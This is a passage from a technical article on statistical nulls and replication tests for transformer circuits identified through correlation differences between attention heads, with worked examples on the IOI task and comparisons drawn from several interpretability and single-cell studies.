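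Relabelling doesn't keep the hubs in place, so heads that merely have many edges can still look specifically connected to each other. Rewiring keeps the hubs in place by repeatedly picking two edges at random, say A–B and C–D, and replacing them with A–D and C–B, unless one of the new edges already exists or would link a head to itself. After many swaps, the partners are random, but every head has as many edges as before. In the hub example, nearly every possible swap just exchanges the hubs' partners, so the overlap stays at about 35 and the enrichment disappears.

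In a graph without such extreme hubs, rewiring links two heads that have $d_i$ and $d_j$ edges with a probability of about

$$\frac{d_i\,d_j}{2m}$$

where $m$ is the total number of edges. With 200 edges, the average head has 2.8. Suppose the 26 reference heads have five each. Every reference pair then has a probability of 5 × 5/400 = 0.0625, and the expected overlap is 325 × 0.0625 = 20.3. The invented result of 20, which had a hypergeometric p-value of 5 in a million, is exactly what rewiring predicts. The reference heads have more edges than other heads, which may be worth reporting, but they are not especially likely to be linked to each other.

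However, rewiring also hides some real enrichment, since the edges of a real circuit add to the edge counts of its heads. Suppose 20 of the 200 edges are real links between reference heads and the other 180 are random. The list then contains about 26 reference pairs, four times the number expected under the hypergeometric test. The reference heads have about four edges each, so rewiring leaves about 13 reference pairs on average, and the enrichment falls to twofold. Experimenters should report both figures. A result must pass both the relabelling and rewiring tests to support a claim about edges, because passing only the relabelling test supports a claim about heads.

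When rewiring the graph, it is more practical to swap edges that join the same broad groups of layers (early, middle or late) than to require that they join the same two layers. The stricter rule would hold both layers and edge counts fixed, but GPT-2 small has 78 possible pairs of layers, counting each layer paired with itself, so the 200 edges average fewer than three per pair. Most swaps would be impossible, and the rewired graphs would look much like the original.

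### Running the whole pipeline on a null case

Rewiring also breaks up many of the clusters that shared inputs create in real correlation graphs, so it underestimates how much the overlap can vary by chance. The remedy is to run the whole pipeline, from prompts to threshold, on a case with no circuit to find.

One such case is a pseudo-task, which compares two sets of prompts that are both unrelated to IOI, such as sentences about wars and sentences about prices. This null keeps the trained model, including its hubs and usual correlations, and still compares sets that differ in wording. Suppose 20 pseudo-tasks give between 5 and 17 reference pairs, with an average of 11. The 20 pairs found for IOI are then a 1.8-fold enrichment. No pseudo-task gives as many, so counting the real task as one of 21 possible outcomes gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048.

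Pseudo-tasks may have weaker correlation differences than IOI, so the experimenter should select the 200 highest-scoring pairs for each task instead of applying the same score cutoff. The experimenter should also check the pseudo-task prompts for repeated phrases. Several IOI heads copy from any repeated pattern, so a pseudo-task with repeated phrases would use them too, making the test too strict. Comparing two halves of the same control set avoids this problem but is too lenient, because the halves differ only by sampling noise.

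A network with random weights is a more radical null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this kind of null in general. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that didn't correct for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond. According to the paper, interpretability methods have produced similarly plausible explanations for untrained networks, and correcting for multiple tests removes only the easy cases. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

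One of its experiments used BERT, a language model from Google, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. Simple classifiers trained on the activations of each layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's results differed significantly from those of the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In another experiment on a small Pythia model, a regression on the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of places. A regression on the embeddings after they had passed through layers with random weights still explained about 38%. Much of the information was already in the words, and the random layers preserved it.

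Correlation differences can arise in the same way. IOI prompts repeat a name, unlike the three-name controls, so even heads with random weights receive inputs that vary differently in the two sets. If a random network yields 150 edges at a threshold where GPT-2 small yields 200, few of GPT-2 small's edges are due to training. Scores computed from weights alone, such as those in Wang's map of GPT-2, don't have this problem because they don't use prompts.

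Random networks are of limited use, though, for testing overlap with a reference circuit. In an untrained network, nothing makes head 9.9 a name mover, so it is interchangeable with any other head in layer 9. The average overlap over many random networks therefore depends only on how the edges are distributed across layers. This null can reveal a bias towards late layers that comes from the architecture and the prompts, but it can't reproduce the hubs that training creates.

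The nulls therefore support different conclusions:

| Null | What it holds fixed | What an overlap above it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypergeometric | number of edges | the edges are not a random set of pairs |
| Relabelling all heads | shape of the graph | reference heads have unusual positions in the graph |
| Relabelling within layers | shape of the graph and edges per layer | the same, compared with other heads in their layers |
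| Rewiring | edges per head | reference heads are linked to each other more than their edge counts predict |
| Pseudo-tasks | trained model and whole pipeline | the overlap is specific to this task |
| Random weights | architecture, prompts and whole pipeline | training produced the overlap |

### A degree-based null in single-cell models

The choice of null made a large difference in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026). Kendiukhov studied Geneformer and scGPT, another transformer for single-cell data. Researchers have used the attention weights of such models to work out which genes regulate which others, and he tested whether this works better than plain correlations between the genes' activity. The statistical problem is the same as for circuits, although the edges link genes rather than components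 of a neural network and don't come from subtracting a control condition.

The reference was TRRUST, a database of known regulators and their targets. In one dataset, 61 of 75,962 candidate pairs were in the database. Ranking the pairs by correlation gave an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking. This result was 6.9 standard deviations above chance, as estimated by shuffling the labels of the pairs.

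A null that preserved each regulator's degree (its number of connections) reached an AUC of about 0.69. Degree therefore accounted for about 0.19 of the 0.26 by which the score exceeded chance, leaving only 0.07 for anything specific to the pairs. If a regulator has many known targets and also correlates with most genes, its targets will rank highly even if they correlate with it no more strongly than other genes do. GATA1 alone accounted for 18 of the 61 known pairs. When Kendiukhov ranked each regulator's candidate targets separately, only 7 of 18 regulators had an AUC reliably above 0.5.

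The remaining 0.07 was still significant (p < 0.005), so the correlations contained some information about pairs. Attention weights from Geneformer did no better by this standard. In another set of cells, their AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the degree-preserving null.

Kendiukhov also compared the edges with simple properties of single genes. The task was to predict which genes would change when an experiment turned down the activity of one gene. Correlations with that gene had an AUC of 0.696, while ranking genes only by how much their activity varied had an AUC of 0.881. A classifier based on three properties of each gene had an AUC of 0.895, and adding correlations or attention weights didn't improve it.

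The same comparison would work for heads. One could predict the reference pairs from each head's layer, its number of edges and the change in its average activation, then add the correlation differences and see whether the predictions improve. They may not, because O'Neill and Bui found that pairs of heads identified the IOI circuit better than single heads only when they tuned the settings.

### Tuning the threshold on the reference circuit

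An enrichment test is not valid if the experimenter used the reference circuit to choose the threshold. O'Neill and Bui's tuned scores have this problem. If an experimenter tried 20 independent settings and there were no real enrichment, at least one would pass a 5% test 64% of the time. Trying different thresholds on a single ranking raises the false positive rate less, because the longer lists contain the shorter ones and so give similar results. But most pipelines also require choosing a token position, summary and control set.

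One way to correct for this tuning is to repeat it in every null draw. If the experimenter tried ten thresholds and reported the highest fold enrichment, they should also take the highest across those ten for each relabelled or rewired graph. Suppose the best threshold gives a fourfold enrichment, and 2% of the relabelled graphs reach this at the same threshold, but 9% reach it at one or more of the ten. The correct p-value is then 0.09. This works for any choice that a program can repeat, but not for a decision the experimenter made after looking at a graph.

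The alternative is to tune on different data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested five Pythia models on continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, which came from four frequency bands or a control band. The study used the control band to choose one threshold per model for the automated search of Conmy and colleagues, then applied that threshold to all five bands. It evaluated the resulting 75 circuits on held-out prompts and compared them with arbitrary sets of edges matched to the circuits. The control band was the only one where the threshold and the circuits came from the same kind of prompt.

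One could tune the correlation-difference method on the reference circuit for the greater-than task, freeze every setting and test it once on IOI. This test is demanding because settings don't necessarily transfer between tasks, as O'Neill and Bui's cutoff for the docstring task showed.

Holding out only some of the data from the same task is a weaker safeguard, as the single-cell study shows. Kendiukhov chose layer 13 of Geneformer using brain cells, before looking at the experiments that turned genes down. In those experiments, attention in layer 13 did about as well as correlation (0.704 and 0.703). He then selected a layer by cross-validation within the experiments. All five rounds chose layer 15, which beat correlation by 0.04, and the advantage remained significant after correction for testing 18 layers. But in an experiment that turned genes up, attention in layer 15 did clearly worse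 than correlation. Cross-validation protected against noise in the first experiments, but it couldn't reveal that the advantage was specific to them.

### When the reference circuit is incomplete

A selected edge outside the reference circuit counts as false even if the model uses it. Suppose the reference contains a random half of the true edges, and 20 of 200 selected edges are in it. About 40 of the selected edges are then true, so precision is measured as 10% instead of 20%. On average, fold enrichment doesn't change, because halving the reference halves both the observed and the expected overlap. Recall also stays the same on average. All of these measures become noisier when the reference contains few edges.

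References rarely omit pairs at random. Patching can miss heads that have little effect on their own because other heads can take over their function. The IOI reference includes eight backup name movers, but their selection was arbitrary. These heads take part in 172 of the 325 reference pairs, so more than half of the reference depends on that selection. Without them, the remaining 18 heads form 153 pairs, and the expected overlap for 200 edges drops from 6.3 to 3.0. Reporting the enrichment with and without the backup heads would be sensible.

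Of Zhang and colleagues' seven heads, only 8.3 isn't in the reference. It is in the same layer as two S-inhibition heads and may have a related function, or the method may have selected it by mistake. The reference can't show which is true, so the only way to find out is to intervene on the head itself.

References based on what people can name have gaps as well. In Kendiukhov's study of hubs in Geneformer, 46% of all the features matched no known biological pathway, including 8 of the 20 largest hubs. A reference that contained only named features would omit nearly half of the features, including some of the most connected. Kendiukhov considers the unmatched hubs evidence that analyses limited to named features miss the most important ones, but the hubs were no more likely to be unmatched than other features (40% versus 46%).

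A reference can also favour a method if both rely on similar data. Some entries in TRRUST may have come from correlations between genes, which would make correlations look more accurate than they are. Kendiukhov therefore repeated the test with the 58% of entries for which the direction of regulation is known, since those usually require more direct evidence. The AUC fell only from 0.764 to 0.736. The IOI circuit is less prone to this bias because Wang and colleagues found it by intervention.

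### Comparing the task with other tasks

Most tasks have no reference circuit, which leaves the second meaning of enrichment. The experimenter selects a set of edges $E$ on half of the prompts, then measures their average correlation difference on the unused IOI prompts and on each of several other tasks:

$$\bar\Delta_t = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\left(r_{ij}^{\,t} - r_{ij}^{\,c(t)}\right)$$

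where $c(t)$ is the control set for task $t$. The prompts must be new, because the selection picked pairs whose differences happened to be large on the old ones. Suppose the average is 0.28 for IOI, 0.25 for greater-than and 0.22 for the docstring task. The selected pairs then become more strongly linked on all three tasks, perhaps because all three complete a template. Averages of 0.28, 0.03 and 0.05 would suggest that the links are specific to IOI.

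To test this, one can rank the tasks by $\bar\Delta_t$. If IOI comes first out of twelve, the p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 tasks besides IOI. The choice of tasks matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that two versions of greater-than, one about years and one about prices, used nearly the same components. Edges selected for one version would probably be just as strong on the other, which would be no reason to reject them.

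Tests for the two kinds of enrichment can also give different results. Zhang and colleagues found nine heads in the first three layers that mattered for all twelve tasks. One of them, head 0.1, is in the reference circuit as a duplicate token head. Edges between 0.1 and the S-inhibition heads would count as correct in an overlap test but might not look task-specific in a comparison with other tasks.

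## Whether the same edges return on new prompts and models

If a selected edge belongs to the circuit for a task, another experimenter who repeats the study should find it again. A repetition can change several things, and an edge that survives one change may not survive another:

| What changes | Measure | What to compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts, with the same templates and controls | selection frequency of each edge, overlap of the lists | overlap expected by chance |
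| Templates | overlap of the lists | overlap on new prompts from the same templates |
| Control set | overlap of the lists | overlap on new prompts with the same kind of control |
| Analysis settings | rank correlation of the scores | rank correlation on new prompts with the same settings |
| Model | share of edges that join heads with particular roles | the same share in rewired graphs |

Nobody appears to have measured any of these for correlation differences. The available evidence comes from methods that use patching, gradients or ablation, so it can show what kinds of instability to expect but not how large they will be.

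### How much overlap to expect

The selection frequency of an edge is the share of repeated runs that select it. The Jaccard similarity described earlier for sparse features can measure the overlap of two whole lists, counting edges instead of tokens. Two lists of 200 edges that share 100 have a similarity of 100/300 = 0.33. Two random lists of this size would share only about four of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs of heads, a similarity of 0.01.

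Hubs greatly raise the overlap expected by chance. Suppose both lists consist of 100 edges from head 9.9 and 100 from head 10.0, with partners chosen at random each time. Each hub has 143 possible partners, so the lists share about 70 edges per hub, and their overlap is 140/260 = 0.54. This overlap arises only because both lists have the same hubs. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods* (2019) describes a significance test that resamples the two lists separately to break any dependence between them. Applied to edges, this test would treat all pairs of heads as interchangeable and count 0.54 as overwhelming evidence that the same edges return. Rewired graphs that keep the hubs give a better estimate of chance overlap.

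Even a perfectly stable circuit produces an overlap well below 1. In the earlier invented example, 60 real edges had an average $z$ of 4, and a threshold of p = 0.001 selected 46 of them along with 10 false edges. On a second set of prompts, each real edge again has a 76% chance of passing the threshold. About 35 edges then appear in both lists and 77 in at least one, so the overlap is about 0.45.

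This matters for any fixed standard of overlap. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tentatively suggest a minimum average of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. On independent sets of prompts, our example couldn't reach 0.8 even if every run found all 60 real edges. Each run would also add 10 different false edges, so two runs would share only 60 of the 80 edges found between them (0.75). Reaching 0.8 under the Bonferroni threshold, which admits almost no false edges, would take a little over 200 prompts per set if 100 gave the $z$ of 4.

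Rank correlation avoids the threshold by comparing the scores directly. But in this example, Spearman's correlation over all pairs would be only about 0.02, because the scores of more than 99% of the pairs are pure noise. A more informative method is to choose a few hundred high-scoring pairs on one set of prompts and correlate their scores across two other sets.

### What bootstrap samples can show

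A false edge can return in most bootstrap samples, so an edge's selection frequency is not the probability that it is real. Suppose a false edge gets a $z$ of 3.5, just above the threshold of 3.29. Bootstrap scores scatter around the observed score, so the edge returns in about 58% of samples. It would return with the same sign in only about one in 2,000 new sets of prompts. *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (2019) found that resampling could give reliable confidence in the edges of a causal graph only in some circumstances.

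Bootstrap samples are also noisier than the original data, because resampling adds sampling error to the error already there. This doubles the variance of $z$ for a pair with no real difference. A threshold that admits 10 false edges in the original data therefore admits about 205 in each bootstrap sample. Multiplying the threshold by $\sqrt2$ corrects for this.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used bootstrap samples to choose edges for a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They scored edges with EAP-IG, the more accurate of the two gradient methods that Yin and colleagues had compared with CircuitLasso. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges with a non-negligible average score were positive in some of ten samples and negative in others, so it was unclear whether they helped or hurt the model's performance. To remove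 unstable edges, Nikankin and colleagues calculated the interval

$$\mu_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the average and standard deviation of an edge's score over $\tau$ bootstrap samples. They kept the edge if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed threshold.

This filter is more lenient than it looks because dividing by $\sqrt\tau$ makes the interval too narrow. The standard deviation $\sigma_e$ already estimates how much the score would vary with new data, and drawing more bootstrap samples adds no data. With ten bootstrap samples and a threshold of zero, about 55% of edges with no real effect would pass. Anyone who adapts the filter to correlation differences should leave out the division.

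Even so, the filter improved one of the benchmark's two scores in all six combinations of model and task on the validation data. That score is higher when the method finds components that help the model do the task. The filter worsened the other score, which measures how closely the circuit matches the full model, in four of the six combinations. Stable edges are therefore not necessarily the ones that best reproduce the model.

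### How stable are circuits found with gradients?

Méloux and colleagues repeated EAP-IG on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap was 0.561 across bootstrap samples, 0.790 across new datasets and 0.799 across paraphrased prompts.

Resampling seems unlikely to change a circuit more than rewording does. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the gap between the two averages. The averages also cover different cases, since nobody paraphrased the verb agreement prompts. The bootstrap circuits were also worse, with output that differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts, compared with 15% for the paraphrase circuits. These figures show that circuits vary, but they are weak evidence that paraphrasing is harmless.

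Some of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured effects in GPT-2 small by exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. Gradient estimates varied more, with standard deviations that often exceeded the average. Even if the standard deviation equals the average effect, averaging over 300 prompts would reduce the error to about 6% of that effect. The circuits probably change mainly because many edges have scores close to the cutoff, so small errors can change which ones are included.

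Changing the analysis settings had a larger effect. For greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven combinations of settings gave circuits of 10 to 33 edges. The 10-edge circuit and the most central of the seven, which had 28 edges, shared only three of the 35 distinct edges between them, an overlap of 0.086. Yet six of the seven circuits were about equally accurate, disagreeing with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. On IOI the settings also gave different circuits, but all of them disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so there was little reason to expect them to share edges.

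The corrupted prompt in patching has much the same role as a control prompt. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token vectors, and the circuit they found changed with the amount of noise. Changing the control prompts could likewise change which correlation differences are large, even if the task prompts stay the same.

A better estimate of each edge's effect can reduce the instability. Both EAP-IG and a new method called CEAP, from Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. If $a_k$ is an activation after $k$ steps and $g_k$ is the gradient of the output score with respect to it, the two scores are

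$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

Suppose the gradient is 4 in the first of two steps, where the activation stays at 0, and 0 in the second, where the activation rises to 1. EAP-IG gives a score of 2. CEAP gives 0 because the activation changed only when the output was insensitive to it. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each set. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while reproducing the model about equally well. So part of the instability in EAP-IG comes from the scoring method.

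### Different wordings, different circuits

Some differences remain however good the method is, because the model does the task differently on different prompts. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that a model answered correctly. They wrote 3,000 prompts using 15 wordings, each with the names in two orders. In one order the repeated name comes second in the opening clause, as in the example with Mary and John, and in the other it comes first.

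The ACC++ method works backwards from the answer. To explain why each important head attends to a particular token, it splits the head's input into separate directions and finds a small set of earlier outputs without which the attention weight would fall below a threshold. It needs only one forward pass and no patching.

Franco and colleagues then grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance, which is one minus the overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clearly separate groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma 2 2B, neither factor separated them cleanly. The groups were sharpest when an edge counted as shared only if it also used the same direction, and weaker when only heads or edges were compared, so two prompts can use the same pair of heads to pass different information.

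This affects how one should calculate correlations. Suppose two heads correlate at 0.6 when the repeated name comes second and at 0 when it comes first, with the same averages and variances in both cases. In an even mixture of 100 prompts, they correlate at 0.3. If the correlation on 100 controls is 0, $z$ is only 2.2. Using only the 50 prompts with the repeated name second and 50 matching controls gives a $z$ of 3.4, despite half the data. If the correlation were −0.6 in the other order, the mixture would hide the link completely. (Mixing templates can also create correlations that exist in neither, as described earlier.)

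Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division for verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups of templates, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. They conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

The number of circuits a task has also depends on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by how many digits each of the two numbers had, from one to eight. For each type, Sun measured how much removing each edge in Gemma 2 2B affected the answer, then compared the types by the rank correlation of these effects. With a correlation cutoff of 0.4, all 64 types belonged to one family. With 0.6 there were about five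 families, including one for problems where the first number is longer and one for those where the second is longer. As the cutoff approached 1, every type became its own family. The division at 0.6 matches a difference in the model's behaviour, because swapping the two numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

### When circuits for different tasks share most of their parts

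Subtracting control correlations assumes that much of what matters for a task is specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this for heads and MLP layers in seven models, on six tasks ranging from addition and IOI to science questions. For each task, they used EAP to find a circuit for each of 1,000 examples and kept the components that recurred across examples. They then set these components to zero and measured accuracy on that task and on the others.

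In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 99%, and ablating other tasks' circuits lowered it by the same amount on average. On the harder set of science questions, accuracy fell by 41% when the task's own circuit was ablated and by an average of 40% for the others. The circuits shared most of their components. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, the overlap between two tasks' circuits was typically 0.46 to 0.89, compared with about 0.05 by chance. One exception was a colour-copying task in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, where ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 68% and ablating the others lowered it by an average of 42%.

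The addition result is less informative than it looks, because accuracy can barely fall further after a 99% loss. Zeroing whole MLP layers may simply break the model. In a later version of the paper, Li and Subramani found that 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B were MLP layers. Accuracy falls less on the science questions, which leaves room for a difference, but they still show none.

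They also separated each pair of circuits into the components they shared and those exclusive to one task. The shared components caused the largest drop on every task except addition. The exclusive components generally damaged other tasks about as much as their own, and those exclusive to IOI had little effect on IOI. The components exclusive to addition were an exception, causing a 95% drop on addition and a 25% drop on the other tasks.

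This is a problem for a method that looks only for differences between prompt sets. If the shared components behave alike on task and control prompts, their correlations cancel in the subtraction, which removes the most important part of the circuit. The remaining components are the ones for which Li and Subramani found the least evidence of a role in the task.

However, they tested whole components, not the links between them. Two heads can both belong to every circuit but exchange information on only one task. Similarly, Mohapatra and Bassett found that one head's effect on another changed with the question. A correlation difference could detect such a link, but comparing the circuits' components would miss it. An experimenter who finds one should describe the link, not the heads, as task-specific.

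Using finer components makes circuits more specific but less consistent. When Li and Subramani used individual neurons, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. But few neurons recurred across examples of the same task, and removing the IOI neurons left IOI accuracy unchanged. Sparse features in Gemma 2 2B gave similar results. Recording features instead of heads may therefore make the edges more specific to a task but harder to find again.

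### The same task in other models

Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small does not correspond to head 9.9 in another model, so the overlap between edge lists from two models is undefined. One can instead classify heads by what they attend to and check whether the selected edges connect the same classes in both models.

Even the classes may not carry over. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied IOI and three other tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters. For each model, Xu selected heads by their attention pattern, replaced their outputs with an average, and compared the damage with that from ten random sets of heads in the same layers. On IOI, accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

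| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Accuracy before removal | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |

In every model, the recipe found a class of heads whose removal did far more damage than removing random heads, but the class was different each time. In Pythia, heads that attend to the right name looked like name movers, yet removing them slightly improved the model. Removing the heads selected for the greater-than task had an effect of 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo.

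The choice of score also affects which heads appear to matter. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads barely changed how often the right name came first, but it reduced that name's average lead over the wrong name from 3.95 to 0.95.

The correlations of previous token heads tend to cancel in the subtraction, so a correlation-difference method could easily miss these heads, the class that mattered most in Pythia 1B. But previous token heads are useful for any text, so the 82-point drop may reflect general damage to the model more than a role in IOI.

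Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name only 57% of the time, compared with 99.3% in the original IOI tests by Wang and colleagues. The prompts were not identical, but such a large gap suggests that the set-ups also differed in some other way, so comparisons between the two studies call for caution.

### Noise or several equivalent circuits?

When two runs return different edges, the method may be noisy, or the model may contain several sets of edges that work equally well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers the best evidence that there are several such sets. For each model and frequency band (a range of how common the tokens are in the training data), the study found a circuit on each of three draws of prompts. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, which means they shared a little over half of their edges. Circuits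 from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366. The gap between same-band and different-band overlap was small but distinguishable from zero in all five models.

That could mean the models copy rare and common words differently. To test this, the study started with the edges found in the circuits for every band and added those found for only one band. The average improvement on other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on that band, which suggests that the added edges were not specialised for it. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges returned in all three draws. Edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

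The tests could detect specialisation where it existed. The study trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and ablation confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. The same analysis found different edges and different functions in those six. The analysis did not examine individual token positions or sparse features, so the models might still treat rare words differently at that level.

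These results fit both readings. The automated search by Conmy and colleagues removes edges one at a time. If two edges can replace each other, the search can remove whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes necessary. This redundancy in the model makes the search unstable, because a small change in the prompts can reverse which edge is kept.

A correlation difference doesn't choose between equivalent edges, because it scores each pair of heads without regard to the others. If two pairs carry the same information, both should score highly. Unstable edges in a correlation study are therefore more likely to come from sampling noise, or from prompts that use different mechanisms, than from a choice between equivalents. Regressions with a sparsity penalty, such as CircuitLasso, do make such choices, since they tend to keep one of two nearly identical predictors and drop the other.

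Equivalence is also less plausible when the wording changes than when only word frequency changes. Changing the order of the names in an IOI prompt changes where the answer appears. Wu and colleagues describe two sentences whose circuits were not interchangeable. Patching the circuit from one into the other should have encouraged plural verbs but encouraged singular verbs instead.

One can check for noise without intervening on the model by taking the edges that appear in only one of two lists and measuring them on a third set of prompts. In the invented example, each list has about 21 such edges, of which 11 are real and 10 are false. Their average $z$ should be about 2, compared with about 0 if they were all noise and about 4 if they were all real. Another check is to collect more prompts, which raises the overlap between the lists if the problem is noise but has little effect if the lists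 come from templates that use different circuits.

### A protocol for correlation differences

An experimenter could test all of this with a few thousand prompts:

1. Fix every setting in advance, using another task.
2. Draw two new sets of task and control prompts from the same templates, run the whole procedure on both, and calculate the overlap. This is the most that any later comparison can be expected to reach with the same number of prompts.
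3. Run the procedure separately on different groups of templates, and on each order of the names.
4. Keep the task prompts and replace the controls, for example using two-name sentences that repeat both names instead of three-name sentences.
5. Change the token position, the summary of each head's output and the type of correlation, one at a time, and calculate the rank correlation of the scores.
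6. Repeat the study in a second model and compare the roles of the linked heads.

If the overlap is 0.45 on new prompts, 0.40 on new templates and 0.10 with new controls, the edges depend mainly on the choice of controls. The experimenter should then describe them as differences from that control set, not as the circuit for the task.

Keeping only the edges that return in most runs can improve a circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a majority vote over three draws raised the accuracy of the circuits by about 5 percentage points. But if the sets of prompts differ only by chance, it is better to pool them. In the invented example, requiring an edge to pass in at least two of three sets would keep about 51 of the 60 real edges and almost no false ones, while analysing the three sets together under the Bonferroni threshold would find nearly all 60. Separate runs are more useful when the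 templates or controls differ, because pooling would hide which edges depend on them.

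## Testing the edges by intervention

A correlation difference can pass every statistical test described so far even if the model never uses the link. To find out whether the model uses the link, an experimenter has to change something inside the model and see how the output changes. Researchers have done this for groups of heads with correlated activity, for paths between two heads and for links between sparse features, but apparently not yet for a list of correlation differences.

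### Removing a group of heads

The closest attempt is the closure test by Xu, the study from which the earlier section on recording took its attention summary. Xu looked for groups of heads that become focused on the same passages, removed each group, and checked whether the model got worse. The test used 2,000 passages at a time, either natural text or synthetic passages with a repeated pattern to continue. It has six steps:

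1. Record each head's largest attention weight at one token of every passage, and code it as +1 if it exceeds the head's median and −1 otherwise.
2. Fit a pairwise Ising model to these values.
3. Group the heads so that the strongest couplings fall within groups.
4. Choose one group to test.
5. Set the outputs of its heads to zero and measure the loss, the accuracy and the logit of the right token on the same passages.
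6. Do the same for five random sets with the same number of heads.

The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets. If $s_i$ is the value of head $i$, it gives each combination of values the probability

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j\Big)$$

where $h_i$ controls how often head $i$ is +1 and $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between two heads. For just two heads that are each +1 half the time, the correlation is $\tanh J$. In the tightest group Xu found, the average coupling was 0.34, which on its own would give a correlation of 0.32.

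Like a partial correlation, a coupling can distinguish a direct relation between two heads from a correlation due to a shared driver. If heads B and C each have a coupling of 1 with head A but a coupling of zero with each other, they still correlate at 0.58.

Calculating these probabilities exactly for Pythia 1B's 128 heads would require a sum over $2^{128}$ combinations. Xu instead predicted each head from all the others by logistic regression, using

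$$\log\frac{P(s_i=+1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(s_i=-1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j\ne i} J_{ij}s_j$$

and averaged the two estimates of each coupling. The extra work may not have been worth it. In a side comparison, mutual information, which looks at each pair separately, matched known classes of heads about twice as well.

For a group to pass, removing it must raise the loss and lower both the accuracy and the logit of the correct token. At least one of these changes must also be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the average for the random sets, and at most one random set may raise the loss as much. The table gives the distance from the random average, in standard deviations, as $z$.

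| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average for random sets | $z$ for loss | Change in right token's logit | $z$ for logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.83 | −1.57 | −2.68 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.05 | −0.64 | −2.06 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 | −4.88 | −50.9 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 1.95 | −3.00 | −52.5 |
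| OLMoE-1B-7B, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.64 | −1.52 | −2.97 |

The groups in Pythia and OLMo all passed, and the one in OLMoE failed. The clearest pass was OLMo on natural text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. The loss rose less there than in the synthetic test, so the $z$ of 36.4 mostly reflects how little the five random sets differed from each other.

Xu recommends the logit of the right token as the main measure, but it can be misleading. The loss on a passage is

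$$\text{loss} = \log\sum_v e^{\ell_v} - \ell_{\text{right}}$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Lowering every logit by 3 leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In Pythia on natural text, the right token's logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Xu attributes the small rise in loss to later layers making up for the missing heads. A simpler explanation is that most of the fall was common to the tokens the model considered likely. Accuracy did fall, from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads had some effect, but the $z$ of −52.5 greatly overstates it.

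### When removing the group improves the loss

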